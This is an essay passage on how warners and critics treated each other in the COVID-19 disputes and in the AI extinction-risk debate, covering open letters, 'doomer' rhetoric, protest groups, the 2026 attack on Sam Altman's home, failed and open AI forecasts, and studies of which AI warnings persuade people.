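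A French Senate inquiry, reported by Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet (2020) in *Santé publique*, attributed the mask shortage directly to the director general of health's decision in 2018 not to replace about 600 million surgical masks that had failed a quality standard. It also criticised earlier officials for misreading expert advice and running down the stock of higher-grade masks. This explanation differs from a cry-wolf effect, which the shortage resembles.

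The director general, Jérôme Salomon, had warned Emmanuel Macron in 2016 about a catastrophic pandemic and, The Irish Times reports, once had a poster in his office reading "We are all gonna die". He is therefore unlikely to have concluded from 2009 that pandemics were a false alarm. Bachelot's experience may have made it politically easier to let the stock shrink, but tight budgets and confusion over who should buy masks also contributed.

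### The laboratory-origin dispute

COVID-19 first appeared in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a leading laboratory for research on bat coronaviruses. Some people suspected the virus had escaped from the laboratory. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in The Lancet to "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They also wanted to support Chinese colleagues who were facing rumours and threats.

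Peter Daszak, who organised the statement, ran EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that had passed government research money to the Wuhan laboratory. The signatories declared no competing interests. In emails released later, Daszak told a colleague that they would avoid linking the statement to their collaboration "so we maximize an independent voice". The Lancet published a fuller disclosure of his interests in June 2021.

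In March 2020, the biologist Kristian Andersen and four co-authors wrote in Nature Medicine that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". In early February, Andersen had told his co-authors in a private message that a laboratory escape was "so friggin' likely". He later explained that new evidence, including similar viruses in pangolins, had changed his mind. But a week after that message, he had written in an email that the evidence was not conclusive enough for high confidence in any of the main theories. Readers of the paper would not have guessed that Andersen and his co-authors had been so uncertain a few weeks earlier.

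People used "conspiracy theory" both for the claim that China had built a biological weapon and for the suggestion that a researcher had accidentally caught a natural virus, so those who suggested an accident could be ridiculed as if they had alleged a weapon. Robert Redfield, a former CDC director, told Vanity Fair that fellow scientists sent him death threats after he said he suspected a laboratory escape. "I expected it from politicians," he said. "I didn't expect it from science." For several months in 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made.

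In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in Science that a laboratory accident and natural spillover from animals both remained viable explanations for the origin of COVID-19 and needed a proper investigation. One of them, the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey, took the laboratory hypothesis seriously but later led a study that found evidence against it. The study showed that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals.

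The origin of COVID-19 is still unproven. In June 2025, WHO's advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it had requested. In January 2025, the CIA had judged with low confidence that a laboratory origin was more likely, and other American intelligence agencies disagreed with one another.

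The scientists who dismissed the laboratory hypothesis may therefore be right about the origin, but they were wrong to present the question as closed. Their dismissal didn't persuade the public. By early 2023, about two-thirds of Americans told the polling company YouGov that the virus had probably or definitely come from a Chinese laboratory. The emails and messages gave people who suspected a cover-up evidence that scientists had been less candid in public than in private.

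### The Great Barrington Declaration

On 4 October 2020, professors Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard published a declaration against lockdowns at a libertarian research institute in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. They proposed "focused protection", which meant letting people at low risk live normally and build immunity through infection while society protected the old and the sick.

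Four days later, Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), emailed Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert. Collins called the three "fringe epidemiologists" and wrote that the proposal needed "a quick and devastating published take down of its premises". He soon told The Washington Post that the proposal was a fringe view and dangerous.

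Collins had good scientific reasons to object. Many vulnerable people live with younger relatives or depend on carers, and the declaration did not explain in detail how to keep the virus away from them. Immunity after infection also fades. The first vaccines arrived about two months after the declaration, so many people who avoided infection that autumn could get vaccinated before they were exposed to the virus. The United States had recorded about 210,000 deaths when the declaration appeared, and the total passed 500,000 the following February, even with many restrictions.

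The professors had a stronger case about the costs of restrictions, especially long school closures, which set back poor children most. In 2023, Collins himself said that public health officials had attached "infinite value" to saving a life and none to the disruption of other people's lives.

Attacking a proposal's premises is ordinary scientific criticism, however fierce. Calling the professors behind the Great Barrington Declaration "fringe" was a judgement on the people, and a questionable one. In 2022 John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who had himself criticised lockdowns, found that many leading signatories of both the declaration and its main rebuttal, the John Snow Memorandum, were highly cited scientists. The memorandum, which appeared in The Lancet ten days after the declaration, called the strategy "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence" but did not insult the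 professors.

Collins's email became public in December 2021, and Bhattacharya and his supporters have cited it ever since as proof that the government suppressed debate. The email probably helped the professors' reputation more than a courteous invitation to debate would have.

### What happened to trust

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether they have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests.

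| Date | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 87% | 91% | 85% |
| October 2023 | 73% | 86% | 61% |
| October 2024 | 76% | 88% | 66% |
| October 2025 | 77% | 90% | 65% |

(The party figures include people who lean towards each party.)

Doctors lost trust too. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who rated doctors' honesty and ethics highly fell from 77% in 2020 to 53% in 2024, then rose to 57% in 2025. The fall is smaller when measured from 2019, when the figure was 65%, because doctors enjoyed a surge of goodwill in the first year of the pandemic. A much larger online survey by Roy Perlis and colleagues found a steeper decline, with the share of people who had a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals falling from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024.

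The timing suggests that Collins's email, the most notorious attack on dissenters, was not the main cause of the decline in confidence. Overall confidence in scientists had already fallen to 77% by December 2021, when most people could first have heard about the email, and it was 77% again in 2025. Collins's public remarks and the conspiracy-theory label came earlier, but so did many other things that could have damaged trust.

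One problem was a series of reversals in official advice. In February 2020, the US Surgeon General told people to stop buying masks, saying they did not protect the general public. In April, the CDC recommended that everyone wear one. In 2021, the CDC's director suggested that vaccinated people did not carry the virus, and her agency had to qualify this within days. Changing advice is sometimes right, but it looks worse when the original advice sounded certain.

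In a February 2022 survey of 4,208 Americans by Gillian SteelFisher and colleagues, people with little trust in public health agencies mainly complained that the agencies' advice was inconsistent and politically influenced. Some also objected to excessive restrictions. The complaints about political influence could partly reflect the treatment of dissenting scientists, but they could also reflect President Trump's pressure on the CDC or Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden. Vaccine mandates also angered many people who did not know about the Great Barrington Declaration.

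Partisanship is the most obvious explanation for the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Republican leaders and conservative broadcasters criticised health officials for years, sometimes fairly and sometimes with false claims about vaccines. Their followers would probably have lost some trust even if Collins had written politely.

### Vaccinated and unvaccinated people

Hostility also spread to the public. Alexander Bor, Frederik Jørgensen and Michael Bang Petersen asked people in experiments covering 21 countries how they would feel if a fictional person married into their family. Vaccinated people disliked the idea of an unvaccinated relative about as much as people commonly dislike the idea of a relative from an immigrant or minority group. The researchers found little sign that unvaccinated people felt the same hostility toward vaccinated people, except in the United States and Germany.

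Luca Henkel and colleagues followed more than 5,000 Germans and Austrians from December 2021 to July 2022. Some had come to see their vaccination status as part of who they were. Unvaccinated people who felt this way reacted more strongly against compulsory vaccination and were more likely to carry out their plans to resist it. The study did not show that insults created this identity, but contempt from vaccinated people probably did not weaken it.

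Pressure could still increase vaccination. In January 2022, President Macron said he wanted to "piss off" the unvaccinated by restricting their social lives. His health minister reported that 66,000 people got a first dose the next day, the most since October. They may have been responding to the restrictions, which parliament was debating that week, rather than to Macron's rudeness. Miquel Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimated that requiring a COVID certificate in places such as restaurants had raised vaccination in France by 13 percentage points by the end of 2021.

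In December 2020, fewer than half of French people surveyed intended to get vaccinated, but more than 90% of adults eventually did, according to *The Influence of Social Media and Institutional Trust on Vaccine Hesitancy*. Many of them still doubted the vaccine. French policy achieved high uptake without winning much trust, which could be a problem for later vaccines that governments only recommend.

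### The case for a fast, firm answer

Health officials had reasons to hurry. The scientists who wrote the Great Barrington Declaration met the American health secretary the day after publishing it, so their proposal might have become policy within weeks, while officials waited for a long academic exchange to finish.

False claims about vaccines were even more dangerous. In an experiment by Sahil Loomba and colleagues with 8,000 British and American adults, seeing misinformation reduced the share who would definitely accept a vaccine by about six percentage points. Jacob Wallace and colleagues found that in Florida and Ohio, after all adults could get vaccinated, the excess death rate was 43% higher among registered Republicans than among registered Democrats. They did not know who had been vaccinated, but the gap was largest in counties with low vaccination rates.

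Scientists who supported public health measures also faced worse abuse than being called "fringe". In a 2021 Nature survey of 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, 15% said they had received death threats. Understandably, some of them lost patience.

These are good reasons to answer quickly, and Schmid and Betsch's experiments suggest that silence would have been worse. But the need for a quick answer doesn't justify calling a serious hypothesis a conspiracy theory or hiding doubts. In experiments with Americans and Danes, Petersen and colleagues found that openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it reduced trust. Officials may therefore have to choose between persuading people during an emergency and keeping their trust for the next one.

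### Preparedness and the dissenters in office

The backlash against COVID-19 policies weakened some defences against the next pandemic. By September 2021, lawmakers in at least 26 American states had limited the powers of public health officials, according to a review by KHN, a health news service. President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO in January 2025, partly because of its handling of COVID-19, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. Most other countries moved towards closer cooperation. In May 2025, WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, but they postponed the difficult question of how to share virus samples and vaccines.

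By then some of the dissenters held federal health positions. The Senate confirmed Bhattacharya as director of the NIH in March 2025, and Kulldorff became chairman of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. Both owed their appointments to Trump's election victory and to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., his health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, so the appointments do not show that most scientists or voters had come to agree with the declaration.

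In 2025, Kennedy's department cancelled a contract for an mRNA vaccine against bird flu, and then almost $500 million of other mRNA vaccine projects. The technology had produced some of the first COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year. Bhattacharya defended the decision by saying that "the platform has failed a crucial test: earning public trust". Kennedy and other critics of the vaccines had helped create the public's distrust.

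Putting critics in charge did not restore confidence in the agencies. In polls by KFF, a health research organisation, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines fell from 63% in September 2023 to 47% in January 2026. Trust fell among Democrats under the new leadership and did not rise enough among Republicans to make up for it.

Bhattacharya had promised senators that he would encourage dissent at the NIH. In June 2025, hundreds of its employees protested against cuts to research in the Bethesda Declaration, which they modelled on his own declaration. He replied that they had some "fundamental misconceptions" about his policies, but that respectful dissent in science was productive.

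## How have people who warn about AI and their critics treated each other?

Since 2023, people who warn that AI could cause human extinction and people who think the danger is exaggerated have accused each other of fanaticism, greed and murder, though many experts on both sides have argued politely. Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from the heads of the companies that build it, whereas in the ozone dispute the manufacturers of CFCs denied the danger for years.

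### Two open letters and a book

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. In it, the institute called on laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, but no major laboratory paused. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who study the harm AI already does, replied that it was dangerous to be distracted by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

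In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that attacked nobody and called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers and executives signed it, including Yoshua Bengio; Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google; and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) goals that would keep humans alive. They want governments to stop everyone from building one. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is the likely outcome, not just the worst one, so their argument isn't quite worst-case emphasis.

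### "Doomer", "cult" and "murder"

Before the AI dispute, people on internet forums in the 2000s used "doomer" for those who expected civilisation to collapse when oil ran short. The word now covers people with very different beliefs about AI, and can describe both a professor who wants safety tests and a man charged with attempted murder. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, uses it for people with a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". Fortune called the suspect "a 20-year-old AI doomer" in its headline for *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026).

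Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in July 2025 that he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer. He was answering Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had suggested that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei said in an interview that the claim he wanted to control the industry was an outrageous lie, and Fortune (2025) described the interview as an escalation of their "war of words". That October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would suit it.

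The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that concern about AI risk had become a "cult", and that some AI-risk experts were "paid to be doomers". A few months later, he argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called those deaths "a form of murder".

Some people who warn about AI have been just as harsh as their critics. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, complained in Time in 2023 that the main responses to the danger were "denial, mockery, and resignation". Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, writes in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* that the protest group Stop AI accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone". He also quotes an unnamed leader of another group, PauseAI, as saying that an Anthropic researcher "deserves whatever is coming to her". Tan's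 article itself attacks people who warn about AI, and he gives little context for these remarks.

### Protests and lawsuits

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023, and its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how the movement split over tactics. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to break the law in peaceful protests, and Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organisation, says she "kicked them out". The two men founded Stop AI in 2024. Reichstadter later went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters and went to jail for allegedly violating an order to stay away from OpenAI.

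In November 2025, Kirchner allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared. Callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. According to the essay *You can't trust violence*, one person worried about extinction had phoned AI companies to warn them about Kirchner. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year and has always been committed to nonviolence.

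Executives' warnings have also been used in lawsuits against their companies. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs cited company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* in Claims Journal. In September, chatbot subscribers had sued four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Executives now have a legal reason to say less about the danger, whether or not they believe in it.

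### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who was carrying kerosene and a document about "our impending extinction", according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

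The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's CEO pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and other charges. In June, police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel and might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). His lawyer said in July that he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack. A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

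There was other violence that month. Four days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Two days after the firebombing, there was gunfire at Altman's home. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* that authorities linked only the firebombing to hatred of AI.

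### Was rhetoric to blame?

Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that San Francisco's district attorney asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" but blamed nobody in particular. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if it doesn't call for violence.

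Altman initially asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" and said that fear about AI was justified. He also called a critical New Yorker article about him "incendiary", but later regretted the word, according to The AI Daily Brief. Within weeks he was blaming competitors, saying that "doomerism" from other laboratories and the way Anthropic talked about OpenAI had not helped, according to index.vn's *Sam Altman criticizes Anthropic's Claude Mythos marketing as fear-based*.

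Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* makes a more philosophical charge. If preventing enough harm justifies an action, and AI might kill everyone, then almost any action to stop AI could seem justified once petitions fail. Dossier acknowledges that leading warners condemned the attack but thinks they have not answered this argument.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares many of the fears of people who warn about AI, wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that such violence is ineffective and "would be immoral even if it were effective". Someone who holds that view doesn't have to calculate whether an attack would save lives. Tan complains that when a journalist asked Yudkowsky why he did not attack data centres, Yudkowsky answered only that it wouldn't work.

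Tan also says that Yudkowsky "called for airstrikes on data centers", without saying who would carry them out. In Time in 2023, Yudkowsky proposed that governments enforce an international ban on large training runs, if necessary by bombing a data centre that broke it. A passage quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten shows that he wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to enforce the ban. The proposal is extreme, but it concerns military action by states. The essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* similarly distinguishes the force behind a law from other violence.

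If the document police found is genuine, the warning of extinction probably influenced the attacker, Moreno-Gama, because the document gives that danger as a reason to kill. But the warning is separate from the insults, and a calm professor who says that AI may kill everyone could frighten an unstable listener as much as an activist who calls Altman a murderer. Moreno-Gama asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when a moderator said yes. After he wrote on PauseAI's server that it was "time to actually act", a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*.

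Tan calls him a PauseAI member with six "community roles", while PauseAI says he had no role in the group and had posted 34 messages in two years. Both accounts could be true, since a "role" on Discord, the chat service PauseAI uses, can be just a label on a user's name.

Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, thinks neither Yudkowsky nor the industry is to blame for a crime they did not encourage, but that words can still make violence more likely. If so, he argues, the anger may also come from seeing rich people block regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $50 million to a political group that opposes many AI laws. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* makes a similar point about Altman. He once called AI perhaps the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and now asks critics to trust democracy while his company lobbies against regulation.

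Researchers at GNET, a network that studies extremism, consider the firebombing part of a "quiet escalation" in attacks on technology over several years. The Indianapolis note was about data centres, not extinction. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of protest groups, and that ignoring their concerns can worsen resentment.

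### How should warners speak?

Soares thinks many warners are too timid. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urged people who fear extinction to say so plainly and without embarrassment. He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so apologising for a belief teaches them to treat it as strange. Warners can be this candid without insulting anyone. Those who instead soften their message to seem reasonable may later look dishonest, as the scientists who hid their doubts about the origin of COVID-19 did.

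In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned against thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious way". He wrote that some of the least sensible voices had become prominent in 2023 and 2024, using "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He thinks they helped cause a political backlash by demanding extreme action without enough evidence. He recommends admitting uncertainty and starting with limited rules.

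Amodei's explanation of the backlash is plausible, but companies also stood to lose billions of dollars from strict laws, however politely anyone proposed them, and he has been given the label himself despite his moderation. Soares and Amodei also disagree about the danger itself. Each is partly recommending the tone that suits his own estimate, since someone who thinks extinction is almost certain can't honestly sound like someone who thinks it is only possible.

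### Who gains from the warning, and who from the doubt?

Some critics object mainly to whom the warnings serve. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophes to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that the executives who signed the pause letter did not pause their own AI work, and that Musk, for example, announced a new AI company in July 2023.

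This may describe some executives, but not Bengio or Hinton, who had no AI product to promote, or Yudkowsky, who wants to ban the industry's most ambitious work. Kayser-Bril also attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although a nonprofit published it and many academics signed it.

Seth Baum (2018) expected companies to do the opposite. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, he argued that profit-seeking companies could promote doubts about the danger to avoid regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies had. He thought this would probably work, because the subject is uncertain and there are plenty of skeptics to quote. But he judged that most skepticism at the time was honest intellectual debate. Brockman's donation shows that people in the industry will now pay to resist regulation, though that is different from paying experts to spread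 doubt. Companies can also do what both Baum and Kayser-Bril describe, by stressing the danger to investors and playing it down to legislators.

Some critics think AI poses no threat of extinction. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis, a technology policy expert at the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" and the concern about it "hysteria". He lists earlier predictions that failed, such as worldwide famine, but these failures are little evidence about AI. He also spends most of the article explaining why people believe the warning rather than why it is wrong. One of his examples is weak too. He mocks a forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions by citing 7 million COVID-19 deaths. That is roughly the number officially reported, while the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021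 alone.

Ben Landau-Taylor makes a more careful version of the argument in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. He accepts that technology could destroy civilisation one day and that each warning should be judged on its merits. He objects that warners repeatedly jump from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". In his account, intellectuals state their assumptions, journalists and activists drop them, and the public loses interest after 20 or 30 years without a catastrophe. This pattern fits nuclear winter quite well. But he mentions that wealthy countries made industry control its pollution and that substitutes replaced CFCs, so some of his failed apocalypses may be cases of the prevention paradox.

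Many expert skeptics have no obvious political motive and give detailed reasons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions will adopt AI slowly, as they did electricity, which leaves time to correct mistakes. Later that year, they wrote an article with some of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity, setting out shared views that included support for more transparency from AI companies. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, thinks that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence and that engineers can build safe goals into later systems. He is sincere but can be rude, and has called the fear of AI taking over "preposterously ridiculous".

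### Have AI warners cried wolf?

In December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. Testing this charge requires predictions with dates.

| Who and when | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's institute, 2001 | Its own AI would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Failed |
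| Musk, 2014 | Risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, ten at most | No AI catastrophe by 2024, though the wording is vague |
| OpenAI, 2019 | People could misuse its GPT-2 model, for example to write fake news | OpenAI released it in full nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse |
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | Bet an economist that AI would end the world before 2030 | Open |
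| Amodei, 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | Open until 2030 |
| Authors of *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI as capable as humans most likely in 2027, with median estimates from 2028 to 2032 | Open |
| Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, 2026 | AI would automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months | Open until 2027 |

The clearest failed prediction, by Yudkowsky's institute, was as much a hope as a warning, because at the time he wanted to build the kind of AI it predicted quickly. OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 concerned spam and propaganda rather than extinction. Lehane told the San Francisco Standard that extreme predictions "haven't come to fruition", and Angelo supports him by citing the US unemployment rate of 4.3% in March 2026. But Amodei had made his forecast less than a year earlier and had said it could take up to five years to come true.

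People who warn about AI have sometimes been right about how fast it would improve. In 2022, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while the researcher Paul Christiano gave 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Some skeptics have made bad predictions. LeCun said in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were soon able to answer such questions. Neither result shows whether a more capable AI would be dangerous.

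Critics often treat proposals as predictions. The people who signed the pause letter wanted time to make AI safer, and did not say that the next model would cause a disaster. Someone who wants safety tests for every model above a certain size may think most of those models will pass. If the threshold turns out to be far too low, the proposal was a mistake and its supporters may lose some credibility, but it was not a false alarm.

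The most famous warnings give no date. Nobody can yet call the extinction statement or *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a failed prediction, but someone who gives no date could also postpone the catastrophe forever. Yudkowsky now makes a point of not giving dates, according to Landau-Taylor, which protects him from embarrassment and makes his warnings harder to test. *AI 2027* took the opposite risk. Like "Doomsday 2000", it had a title more definite than its forecast, and it had to add a note explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year.

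Several of these forecasts have deadlines between 2027 and 2032. If those years pass without a catastrophe or mass unemployment, the charge of crying wolf will be much stronger. Warners might then reply that regulation or safety research had prevented the harm. To support this, they would need the kind of evidence that Y2K engineers had, such as records of dangerous faults found and fixed.

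## Which warnings about AI persuade people, and do the older cases apply?

Americans find warnings about jobs and children more compelling than warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. Extinction warnings can still make people more worried, at least for a few minutes after they read them. No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of insulting skeptics or AI companies in a warning about AI, so the best evidence on that comes from research on other topics.

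### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 American adults which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival). In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

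The researchers suggest that people become defensive when reminded of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They therefore think a message as stark as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may catch people's attention without persuading most of them. These explanations come from older psychological research, and the ranking did not test them.

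Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that three years of prominent extinction warnings have not mobilised the public. They point out that few people searched online for "AI extinction", even after the open letters of 2023. But someone can read about a danger in the news and support a law against it without searching for it.

The four researchers work in advocacy and communications and want to build public pressure for regulation, so they had a reason to look for an effective message, but no obvious reason to prefer messages about jobs to messages about extinction. A bigger problem is that a ranking does not show whether a message changes anyone's mind. The top message might only repeat what people already think, while even the lowest-ranked one might persuade them. Each theme also had just three messages, so one badly worded message can push a whole theme well down the ranking, as a line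 about an AI therapist did for mental health.

The most compelling theme may not be the most useful one for a political campaign. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Can extinction warnings change minds?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) measured changes in opinion rather than preferences. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

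The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But people still thought harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely.

Longer texts can also change readers' views. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI, one of which warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, readers took a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they worried more about humans losing control of AI, the danger central to most warnings of extinction.

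The readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe. This could be awkward for campaigners who want compulsory safety tests, because frightening messages seem to work better when people believe the remedy will work. However, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so the change in questions may explain part of the drop.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

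The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

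These people had chosen to attend and were already unusually worried. About half the audience did not complete both surveys, there was no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. But the result is a reason to doubt that people always refuse to consider talk of extinction. Some newcomers took an extreme claim more seriously after a speaker explained it and answered objections without insulting anyone.

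A warning's persuasiveness may depend on whether the warner can reply to counterarguments. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* summarises a survey of about 570 people in which arguments for AI risk raised the perceived danger by an average of only 1.3%. When people also read counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimate of the danger than raised it.

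### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics such as Kayser-Bril think it does. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how society assesses extreme risks, quotes a Nature editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. In their second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The effect did not appear in the larger third experiment. This is good evidence about individual readers, but weaker evidence about politicians and research funders, who have limited time and money and may have to choose which danger to address.

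Drawing attention to bias in AI may sometimes distract people from warnings that AI could take over. The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, wants people to notice such bias. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends describing AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and is not conscious. In focus groups and interviews, this description seemed to reassure people who had said that AI might one day take over.

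The FrameWorks Institute considers this helpful because it pushes existential fears into the background. But a program doesn't have to be conscious to do serious harm, so people who feel reassured don't necessarily understand the danger better. The research is also fairly old. According to the institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the survey experiments ended in March 2023, and the focus groups that August had only 36 participants.

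### What a real incident adds

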